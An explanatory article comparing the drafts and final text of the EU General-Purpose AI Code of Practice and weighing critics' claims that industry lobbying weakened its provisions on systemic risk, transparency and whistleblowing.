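# The drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the charge that it was watered down

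## What the Code is and what its final text can be compared with

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes how makers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. Its provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups ("the chairs"), wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025. It has three chapters, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider, while the chapter on safety and security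 concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

Critics say the Code grew weaker with each version, under pressure from the companies that would have to follow it. The chairs responsible for safety and security call the final text of their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". Their statement accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

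### The duties in the AI Act

The Code adds no duties to those in the Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets them out briefly.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have reserved their works. And it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers that release a model under a free and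 open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is a legal term with a narrower meaning than the phrase suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition from Article 3(65), under which the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. On that wording, a harm that less capable models could cause just as well falls outside the definition, however serious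 it is.

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
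- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

That is nearly all of it. Article 55 does not list risks, set a minimum time for a test, or specify whether the company or an outsider should carry it out.

Which models fall under Article 55 depends first on the computing power used to train them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten million billion billion single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's guidance on the Act's key concepts, the provider may argue in the notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can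 also designate a model that stays below the threshold. The strictness of the safety and security chapter should be judged with its intended scope in mind, because the chairs drafted it for a handful of large companies, assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under these duties. They warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon take in hundreds of models. A year later the figure in the Act was still 10^25.

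### What a code is for, and what signing brings

Companies need more detail than an instruction to "assess and mitigate", so Article 56 of the Act gives the AI Office the task of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. Such a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, identify the type and nature of the systemic risks, where appropriate, and set out measures for assessing and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. It should also contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". A key performance indicator (KPI) is a test, often with a numerical target, of whether a company has carried out a measure. The words "as appropriate" leave room for argument about whether the Code needs such indicators, which the second draft included and the third dropped.

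The European Commission (2025) says that it focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and that it places more trust in them. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that refuse to sign it, because their own measures are judged against it. Signatories can withdraw at any time. They can also leave out chapters, as xAI did when it signed only the one on safety and security, but they then lose the benefit of the Code for the duties covered by the chapters they leave out.

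The preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already included the caveat that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. By contrast, a harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, would give a company a legal presumption that it conforms. The Code is a stopgap until such a standard exists.

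The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Shortly before the fines became possible, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged but rewrote the paragraph on who judges a code. Previously, the AI Office did this together with the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission now does it and has to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity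 across the EU.

### The authors and the four versions

The AI Office picked the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald the one on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance. Eight vice-chairs worked with them. The AI Office organised the process and gave legal advice, and the chairs were not obliged to find a consensus. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small companies, academics, rights holders and civil society organisations. The Commission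 later put the number at over 1,400, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Critics object to that access, though Article 56 does give providers a different role, since the AI Office may invite them "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and independent experts "may support the process".

The Commission published the versions on these dates:

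| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 |

The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The final text came about ten weeks late, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. If there had been no code when the duties began to apply, or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

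### Watered down from what?

The charge that the Code was watered down is hard to test without saying what stronger baseline it is being compared with. There are three possible baselines: the earlier drafts, the duties in the Act, and what companies were already doing.

The drafts are the obvious baseline, since "watered down" suggests a comparison with an earlier version, and they are public, so anyone can check what was removed. But they were provisional. The chairs described the first draft as "light in detail" and said they might add, remove or modify measures. Five weeks later, in the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that including a piece of feedback at that stage did not guarantee it a place in the final Code, and that they might not yet have got round to revising passages that had stayed the same. They also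 called the KPIs in that draft preliminary. A deletion therefore proves that the chairs changed course, but whether it weakened the Code depends on what the deleted provision would have made a company do and whether its content appears elsewhere under another name.

The Act is a different sort of baseline because it binds providers whether or not they signed the Code. The Commission holds that the Code does not add to or extend the duties in the Act. If so, a provision that went further than the Act did not belong in the Code, and removing it took away nothing the Act required. Where the final text falls short of Article 55, the duty in that article still applies, so a company that did only what the Code lists could be in breach.

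The Commission and the AI Board have assessed the Code against this baseline and confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Their assessment deserves some weight, but the Commission was closely involved in the Code, since its own AI Office had appointed the drafters and run the process. Almost any code would also look good in a comparison with the Act, because Article 55 is so brief that a text can be far more detailed without being much more demanding. For example, the final text names four risks that every signatory to the safety and security chapter must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), while the Act names none. This makes the Code more specific but not obviously stricter, since Article 55 already covers all systemic risks.

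Company practice is the baseline for judging whether the Code changes anything. By July 2025 some developers already tested their models for dangerous capabilities and published safety policies without being legally required to. If the Code merely wrote down what they did, it might be faithful to the Act and still make no difference to them. On paper, the final text sets a higher standard. It commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" Framework, a company-wide document on how they assess and reduce systemic risk. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition says the state of the art "goes beyond best practice". But practice differs between companies and changes from year to year, so there is no single baseline. A rule copied from the most careful company would require nothing new of that company but a good deal of the least careful one. A voluntary practice can also lapse when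 it becomes expensive, so even a rule that only repeats it has some value.

How a provision of the final text compares can depend on the baseline. For example, the second draft had a separate commitment on public transparency about safety. Under the final text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must publish high-level summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to reduce risk, with an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. In a Model Report, a signatory tells the AI Office about the risks of a particular model and the reasons for releasing it.

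On what providers must publish, the final text looks weaker than the draft, which had a separate commitment on the subject. It still goes further than Article 55, which requires providers to report incidents to the authorities but does not require them to tell the public anything about systemic risk. A developer that used to publish a full safety report with every release could sign the Code and publish less than before, while one that had published nothing would have to start.

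## How the text was rebuilt from the first draft to the final version

The drafts are hard to compare with the final text because the chairs reorganised the Code in every round, changing the provisions' numbers, names and sometimes their rank. Under the second draft, companies with the most advanced models would have made 19 commitments on systemic risk. They make ten under the final text, but the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk is about as long as it was before.

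| Version | Date | Top-level units | KPIs | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 22 measures | None yet, but planned | 36 pages |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 21 commitments | 65 | 66 pages |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments | None | 12 pages of commitments, with the measures in separate documents |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 12 commitments in three chapters | None | 40 pages for the safety and security chapter alone |

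### The first and second drafts

The European Commission's first draft had 22 measures. Five applied to every provider, two on documentation and three on copyright, and the other 17 applied only to models with systemic risk. Most measures had sub-measures, 57 in all, many only a sentence or two long. The chairs also included 22 boxes of open questions, such as how to define the tiers of severity, which cybersecurity standards should apply to models with systemic risk, and who would count as an appropriate external evaluator. On points like these, the first draft is a poor baseline for judging whether the Code was watered down, because it had not yet settled on a rule.

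In their drafting plan, the chairs explained why there was so little detail. They wanted broad agreement on structure and principles first, they had not had time to work out detailed proposals, and they intended to update the details last so that the Code would reflect the latest developments. They also meant the Code to have KPIs. They described a hierarchy of measures, sub-measures and KPIs, suggested attaching many KPIs to each provision on a severe risk, and said they had not yet included any because they lacked time.

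Participants had two weeks to comment, and the chairs received 354 replies to their survey. Three weeks after the deadline, the European Commission published the second draft, which was nearly twice as long as the first.

The drop from 22 measures to 21 commitments was mostly a change of labels, with measures renamed commitments and sub-measures renamed measures. For providers in general, the chairs merged five measures into two commitments, one on documentation and one on copyright. On systemic risk, they turned 17 measures into 19 commitments. They separated safety mitigations, which limit what a model will do, from security mitigations, which protect it against theft. They also wrote a separate commitment on risk evaluation, in which a company compares a model's assessed risk with its risk tiers. The 19 commitments contained 52 measures, and the part on systemic risk grew from 19 pages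 to 41.

The second draft had 16 key performance indicators (KPIs) on copyright and 49 on systemic risk, and the chairs labelled the systemic-risk ones "potential". Nine of the 19 commitments on systemic risk had no KPI, including those on safety mitigations, on the decision to release a model and on serious incidents. One KPI on security appeared twice, word for word, under two different measures. The chairs said in their opening statement that they had spent their time refining individual provisions "rather than ensuring all the parts of the Code seamlessly fit together", but they expected the final version to be more detailed, especially in its KPIs.

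The second draft is also the best record of why the text changed, because the chairs added 19 boxes explaining their revisions. Some changes made the Code more demanding. The chairs specified a level of security for unreleased models, which the first draft had left open, after respondents asked for more concrete mitigations. They also added KPIs on internal audit and risk officers in response to stakeholders who wanted stronger oversight inside companies.

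Other boxes record concessions. The first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions about a model. Respondents called this onerous and warned that it could harm internal decision-making. The chairs agreed that it might lead legal departments to insist on approving systemic-risk research before staff could start it, and they dropped the requirement. Four of the 19 boxes attribute an objection to providers, and in all four the chairs describe a change that met the objection at least in part. In one of these, providers feared that having to submit the Model Report before release would turn into a system of prior approval, so the chairs made it due at release.

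The softening began in December 2024, between the first draft and the second. The second draft was already a compromise, and the chairs wrote in it that they had tried to find compromises between the feedback of providers, civil society and others.

### The third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out its commitments in only 12 pages, with the measures in separate documents. It has two commitments for all providers and 16 for models with systemic risk. The chairs said they had focused on streamlining the structure, clarifying, adding essential details and simplifying. They wrote that feedback on the second draft, which included 336 survey replies, had led to substantial changes.

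Three of the 19 commitments on systemic risk lost their headings in this round:

- The list of risks, which the second draft called a taxonomy, no longer had its own commitment. The task of choosing which risks to assess stayed under risk identification.
- Evidence collection, by far the longest commitment in the second draft, with 12 measures, became part of risk analysis.
- The decision whether to develop or release a model became part of the commitment on deciding whether its risks are acceptable.

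The bigger change was the removal of the KPIs. The chairs covered this in one sentence, writing that the draft "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final version either. This reversed what they had planned in November and still expected in December, and they do not explain in the drafting plan why better reporting could replace numerical targets. The chairs also edited the plan itself. In earlier versions, they had included the principle that commitments should be stricter where risks are higher and suggested two ways to achieve this: several KPIs for each measure on a severe risk, and "if-then" rules under which a given capability would trigger given safeguards. In March they kept the principle but removed both suggestions.

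The changes to the copyright part are easier to follow, because its chair and vice-chair showed how the old measures matched the new ones in their introductory note to the European Commission's copyright section. The measures on having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of it were combined into one, and five measures on collecting material from the web became two, which helped reduce the total from 11 to six. The chair and vice-chair wrote that they had kept the core elements in a simpler and clearer form. For documentation, the third draft had three measures and a new form on which providers could record everything in one place, according to the introductory note in the Commission's transparency section.

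Some commitments also remained in the code while their content changed, which a count of commitments would miss. Public transparency was still a separate commitment in March 2025. The December draft would have required signatories to publish their Frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, with some redactions, but the March draft required them to publish information only where this was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The whistleblowing commitment also remained, renamed "non-retaliation protections", but it no longer mentioned internal channels for reporting concerns.

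### The final text

The final round was the longest, with four months between the third draft and the final text, compared with five weeks between the first draft and the second. The three chapters of the final Code have different authors, and each can stand alone. One chair and one vice-chair wrote the chapter on transparency, and another pair wrote the one on copyright. The Future of Life Institute lists one commitment in each of these two chapters, with three measures on transparency and five on copyright.

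The other nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter on safety and security. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments and 32 measures, bringing the whole Code's total to 12 commitments and 40 measures. These ten commitments and their measures fill 21 of the safety chapter's 40 pages. Most of the rest is recitals (introductory statements that guide interpretation), a glossary and four appendices.

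The chapter has no opening statement about the drafting and no boxes explaining changes, so readers who want to know what happened to a provision between March and July have to compare the texts themselves. The table below compares the commitments on systemic risk, with the numbers the chairs gave them in each version.

| Final safety and security chapter | Third draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
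| 1. Framework | 1. Framework; 2. Assessment along the model's lifecycle; 9. Adequacy assessments; part of 14. Notifications | 4. Framework; 6. Assessment along the model's lifecycle; 15. Adherence and adequacy assessment; part of 19. Notifications |
| 2. Risk identification | 3. Risk identification | 3. Taxonomy; 7. Risk identification |
| 3. Risk analysis | 4. Risk analysis; 11. Independent external assessors | 8. Risk analysis; 10. Evidence collection; 16. External risk assessment |
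| 4. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | 5. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | 9. Risk evaluation; 13. Development and deployment decisions |
| 5. Safety mitigations | 6. Safety mitigations | 11. Safety mitigations |
| 6. Security mitigations | 7. Security mitigations | 12. Security mitigations |
| 7. Model Reports | 8. Model Reports; part of 14. Notifications | 5. Model Reports; part of 19. Notifications |
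| 8. Responsibility for risks | 10. Responsibility for risks; 13. Non-retaliation | 14. Responsibility for risks; 18. Whistleblowing |
| 9. Serious incidents | 12. Serious incidents | 17. Serious incidents |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | 15. Documentation; 16. Public transparency | 20. Documentation; 21. Public transparency |

The table shows where each subject went, though individual provisions sometimes ended up elsewhere. For example, the second draft put staged release, in which a company first gives access to a few vetted users, under the commitment on deployment decisions. The final text lists it as an example of a safety mitigation.

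Three subjects that matter a great deal to critics no longer have their own commitments. External assessment is now split between an appendix on model evaluations and a measure on monitoring models after release. Whistleblowing appears in a measure on a company's risk culture. Public transparency takes up one paragraph of the tenth commitment, which also covers documentation.

### What the mergers kept and what they lost

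Merging two commitments removes a heading, but the duties can move elsewhere in the text. Much of the fall from 52 measures on systemic risk to 32 happened this way. In the second draft, five measures listed the security precautions a company had to take, from password rules to background checks on staff. The final text covers the same five subjects in a five-part appendix. Another appendix contains the requirements for rigorous testing and qualified testers, which had also been separate measures. The measures on testing and security oblige signatories to follow these appendices, although a company may substitute other security precautions that achieve the same aim.

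The page counts support the same conclusion. The second draft had 41 pages on systemic risk, including the KPIs and the boxes explaining changes. The final chapter has 40 pages without either. A text that had lost half its duties would probably have become much shorter, though length is a crude measure, since a glossary adds pages but imposes no duties.

The final text has no separate commitment on external assessment, but it keeps the duty in a somewhat narrower form. External evaluators must still test a model before its release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. Both exceptions had counterparts in the second draft. After release, companies must still give outside researchers access to the model and must not retaliate against them for good-faith testing. In the third draft, the chairs asked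 for external assessments of systemic risk, "including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the evaluations.

The whistleblowing commitments were weakened more. Under the second draft, signatories with more than 50 employees committed to setting up reporting channels and protecting people who used them. In the third draft, signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. Under the final text, signatories are asked to promote "a healthy risk culture", with seven examples of what might indicate one. Not retaliating is now only one of these examples, as is informing staff about the company's whistleblower policy. The list ends in "and/or", so a company could point to other items on it. The EU's directive on whistleblowers continues to apply, as the chairs acknowledge in a recital, so employees whom it covers keep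 their legal protection.

As in the second draft, signatories must give the AI Office access to an updated Framework within five business days. But the chairs removed the promise to estimate a model's computing power before training and to notify the AI Office if it would exceed the threshold in the Act. This changes little in practice, because the Act itself still requires notifying the Commission.

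Whether a requirement was weakened sometimes depends on which draft the final text is compared with. Companies have to check periodically whether their Framework is adequate and whether they are following it. The first draft, from November 2024, required this check once a year, and the second, from December 2024, required it every six months. The final text requires it every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to believe that something has gone wrong. That is weaker than the second draft but slightly stricter than the first, which had no such trigger for an earlier check.

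The final version dropped some passages. The preambles of all three drafts stated that a gap in the Code did not absolve providers of their responsibility for systemic risks. The final safety chapter omits this statement, although its recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating those risks. The omission probably changes little in law, since Article 55 binds providers anyway. The chairs had also promised a section on how to review and update the Code. In the third draft this was an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office, but none of the final chapter's four appendices covers the subject.

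The chairs also changed how they separated duties from suggestions. In the systemic-risk part of the second draft, they wrote more than 20 times that signatories "are encouraged" to do something, such as reporting near misses or sending in a Model Report two weeks early. In the final safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues dropped that phrase and wrote what signatories "will" do, often adding that they will do it in an "appropriate" way or giving a list of examples. Some of the suggestions became duties, while others became examples or disappeared. The remaining discretion is less visible, but the glossary limits it by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company therefore cannot defend a measure merely by saying that it was convenient.

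## The critics' case that the Code was weakened under industry pressure

The successive versions show what the chairs changed but seldom why. Critics gave their fullest explanation on 30 April 2025 in *Coded for Privileged Access*, from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying. Drawing on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers, *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies won a much weaker Code than the public could have had.

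By July, the critics' combined argument was that the chairs had removed or softened provisions as the drafts went on, and that the big US developers had asked for the removals. According to this argument, those developers had more access to the drafters than anyone else and could also threaten not to sign, since the Code is voluntary. The critics concluded that company pressure had left the public with less protection than the AI Act promised.

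Anyone can check the removals by reading the drafts, but the rest of the argument depends on letters, lobby papers and interviews, some of them anonymous. The critics' main complaint changed during 2025, from the list of risks in the spring to public transparency in July.

### Objections to the third draft, March and April 2025

The most authoritative protest came from eight people who had negotiated the Act: five sitting members of the European Parliament from four political groups, two former members, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

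They argued that the chairs had applied a capability test in the wrong place. Under the Act, they wrote, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs to the regulated class. Once it does, its provider must assess any systemic risk it poses, and the Code may not exclude a risk because it doesn't come from advanced capabilities. They expected Virkkunen to reject the Code over this if necessary. Their argument is weakened by the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to high-impact capabilities. In their favour, they could quote a recital of the Act that names harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks.

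"Suddenly" is also a little unfair, because the second draft had already separated the risks that every signatory must assess from those that signatories would only consider, such as threats to privacy. The March draft then removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list.

Benifei and colleagues did not mention lobbying in their letter. Fortune (2025) made that connection, reporting that the lawmakers feared weaker rules in the face of lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Kim van Sparrentak, one of the eight, called the Commission's change of position "unbelievable" on social media, according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). The letter is good evidence that the third draft offered less than the negotiators thought they had agreed on, but not of who was responsible.

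Civil-society groups objected to the same change and to several others. In an open letter described by Corporate Europe Observatory, they protested that the third draft made measures against child sexual abuse material and privacy violations voluntary and shifted responsibility for assessment to the companies that build products on a model. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS objected to what it saw as weaker disclosure duties, a retreat from third-party evaluation as the default, a definition of systemic risk that large providers could easily get around, and an erosion of human rights protections, including those for creators.

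Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and the false information that language models produce, walked out of the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the Code would be even weaker without them. One of their representatives told Corporate Europe Observatory that this was a tricky position because taking part also lent their approval to the result.

### Objections to the final text, July 2025

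On 3 July 2025 the organisers presented the main changes at a final online plenary. The next day The Future Society, SaferAI, Pour Demain, the European Writers' Council and others protested in a letter to the Commission and the chairs, which appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025). They had understood from the presentation that the provisions on public transparency had been removed, and they asked for the version from either the second or the third draft to be restored.

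The presenters' reason was that such provisions had no legal basis in the Act. The groups replied by citing the Act's general aim of trustworthy AI, its passages on AI literacy and its requirement that measures be proportionate to the risks. Some of their legal argument is weak. For example, they relied on Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct, not the codes of practice in Article 56. Their practical argument is better. Companies have to write Frameworks and Model Reports for the AI Office anyway, so publishing them, or handing them over on request, would add little work. People exposed to a severe risk without their consent could then find mistakes in the company's reasoning and prepare defences.

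The final text came out six days after this letter and includes a paragraph on publishing summaries where necessary. The chairs either had never meant to drop the subject completely or put part of it back.

A cross-party group of MEPs made a broader complaint. On 9 July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that they had sent the Commission written questions about "the last-minute removal of key areas of the code of practice" and about weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risks. The group included Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky, Michael McNamara and van Sparrentak. Voss posted their letter on LinkedIn. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes the MEPs asking how the Commission could speak of due process when it had not consulted Parliament on such significant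 changes, while most providers "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

Two of the group, Benifei and McNamara, who chair Parliament's working group on the Act, accepted the outcome within a week. They called the final text a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they acknowledged the lobbying and geopolitical pressure on the drafting but thought the result still balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. Benifei also told Andrews's publication that providers had obtained "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thus came close to agreeing that the Code was diluted while denying that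 this ruined it.

In October 2025, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman that the Code excuses providers from documenting a model's energy consumption when they lack the data, although the Act requires it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and explain why it could not assess individual elements of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Lagodinsky's complaint is narrower than the others but legally stronger, because it compares the Code with binding law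 instead of an abandoned draft.

### Access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies, nearly half of the total, on the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI were also on the list.

About 350 other organisations could take part only in the working-group meetings and the plenaries. They submitted questions in advance on an online platform and voted for one another's, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Dinah van der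 Geest of the rights group Article 19 recalled the organisers saying that only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any favouritism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim about the channels is hard to reconcile with the second draft, in which the chairs list provider workshops separately from the working-group meetings.

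The separate workshops may not have been improper. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that later signed the July protest, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". That was true by headcount, but participants have much less influence in a plenary with hundreds of others than in a small workshop.

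A more serious allegation came on 30 June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society. They don't give a source, and the MEPs qualified their version of the claim with "reportedly". But Regnier's denial came two months earlier, so it can't be a response to this allegation. If the claim is right, these companies could object to exact wording in the last weeks, when the other participants had only a presentation of key changes.

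The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they complained to the Ombudsman about two of the firms in June 2025. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft in 2024, when the drafting began, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summaries can influence what drafters notice, but the investigators do not trace any change in the Code to one.

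### Company requests and the changes that followed

The best evidence that lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. After the second draft, Google and Microsoft each sent EU member states a confidential paper arguing that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory saw both papers and found that the companies had used identical wording. In the third draft, the chairs made this risk optional, as the companies had asked.

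The companies made a specific request, and the chairs then made the full change they had asked for. But the Act's definition of systemic risk gave the chairs another possible reason, because less capable models can discriminate too. The AI Office had also noted in the second draft, before these papers, that the list of risks might be better placed in its own guidelines. The identical wording proves that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but not that the chairs acted on their request.

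Corporate Europe Observatory's examples from copyright are less convincing. It reports that Google and Microsoft objected to "copyright due diligence" on datasets acquired from others, and that under the third draft companies had only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. But the second draft had already described this due diligence as "reasonable and proportionate efforts". The group also contrasts a "prohibition" on infringing uses in the second draft with softer language in the third. That prohibition was a clause for companies to put in their terms of use, so it restricted their customers, not the companies. The second draft was stricter in one respect, since companies would have checked random samples from a dataset when its supplier's assurances were insufficient.

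For the December 2024 changes, the chairs' own explanations are better evidence than any lobby paper. Four boxes, including those on publication and on the timing of the Model Report, name providers, so nobody has to infer a motive from the sequence of events. Elsewhere the chairs were vaguer, attributing the objection to sharing internal reports only to "some respondents". The worry about legal departments sounds like it came from inside a company, though an outside safety researcher might share it.

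These concessions help the critics' case less than they may seem to, because the chairs had already made them in the second draft, one of the two versions that The Future Society and its allies asked in July to have restored. The later changes, which angered critics most, are much less well documented, because the final safety and security chapter came without such explanations.

### What companies asked for and did not get

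In June 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe, 2025), a trade body for technology companies, called on the Commission to postpone the Act's timetable, but the Commission refused. The US government had reportedly made the same request in April.

CCIA Europe was also unhappy with the text. On the day of publication, it complained in *AI Act* (2025) of a "disproportionate burden" and of measures that went beyond the Act. It described the safety and security measures as streamlined but still too prescriptive, for example on external evaluations. It said the copyright section had "worsened" because of new measures on complaint handling, search engines and ways for rights holders to opt out. Some of these measures were less new than CCIA Europe suggested, since the second draft already had companies accept complaints from rights holders.

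A trade body's displeasure proves little by itself. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies routinely declare new rules unworkable and then comply. They write that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. A trade body that expects to negotiate again also has little reason to say it is satisfied.

The specific complaints are more useful because anyone can check them against the text. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation during the drafting, and WITNESS thought in March that the chairs were giving in. The requirement survived, with exceptions, so the industry was not able to dictate the Code.

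Other industry statements support the critics' claim that the drafts moved toward industry's position. Twelve digital trade associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In May, business groups warned in a joint statement published by EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, that the Code might deter companies from participating without further changes.

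Google made a similar remark when it agreed to sign, writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". It still objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. Google was speaking of Europe's goals, not its own, and a company announcing its signature has reasons to be polite. But Google had lobbied against the second draft, and it was now acknowledging that the text had moved in a direction it liked, though it did not explain why the text had changed.

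### Pressure as a cause

The companies lobbied hard, they had better access than others, and the chairs granted some of their requests. These facts count against EU officials' denial, reported by the newspaper Dawn in July 2025, that industry pressure had watered down the Code. *Regulating AI Agents*, an academic paper of March 2026, also describes the Code as shaped "to a significant extent by industry participation", but it cites Nemitz and Oueslati's article, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

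The most plausible way companies could have weakened the Code is by threatening not to sign it, which required no secret access. A voluntary code fails if no major developer signs it, and everyone involved knew that. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to treat signatures as the measure of success, which let companies use this threat to dilute the text. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would not give the companies everything, only enough to get them to sign. That account fits the partial concessions better than the idea that the companies wrote the Code. The concessions did not persuade Meta, which announced in February 2025, months before there was a final text, that it would not sign, and never did.

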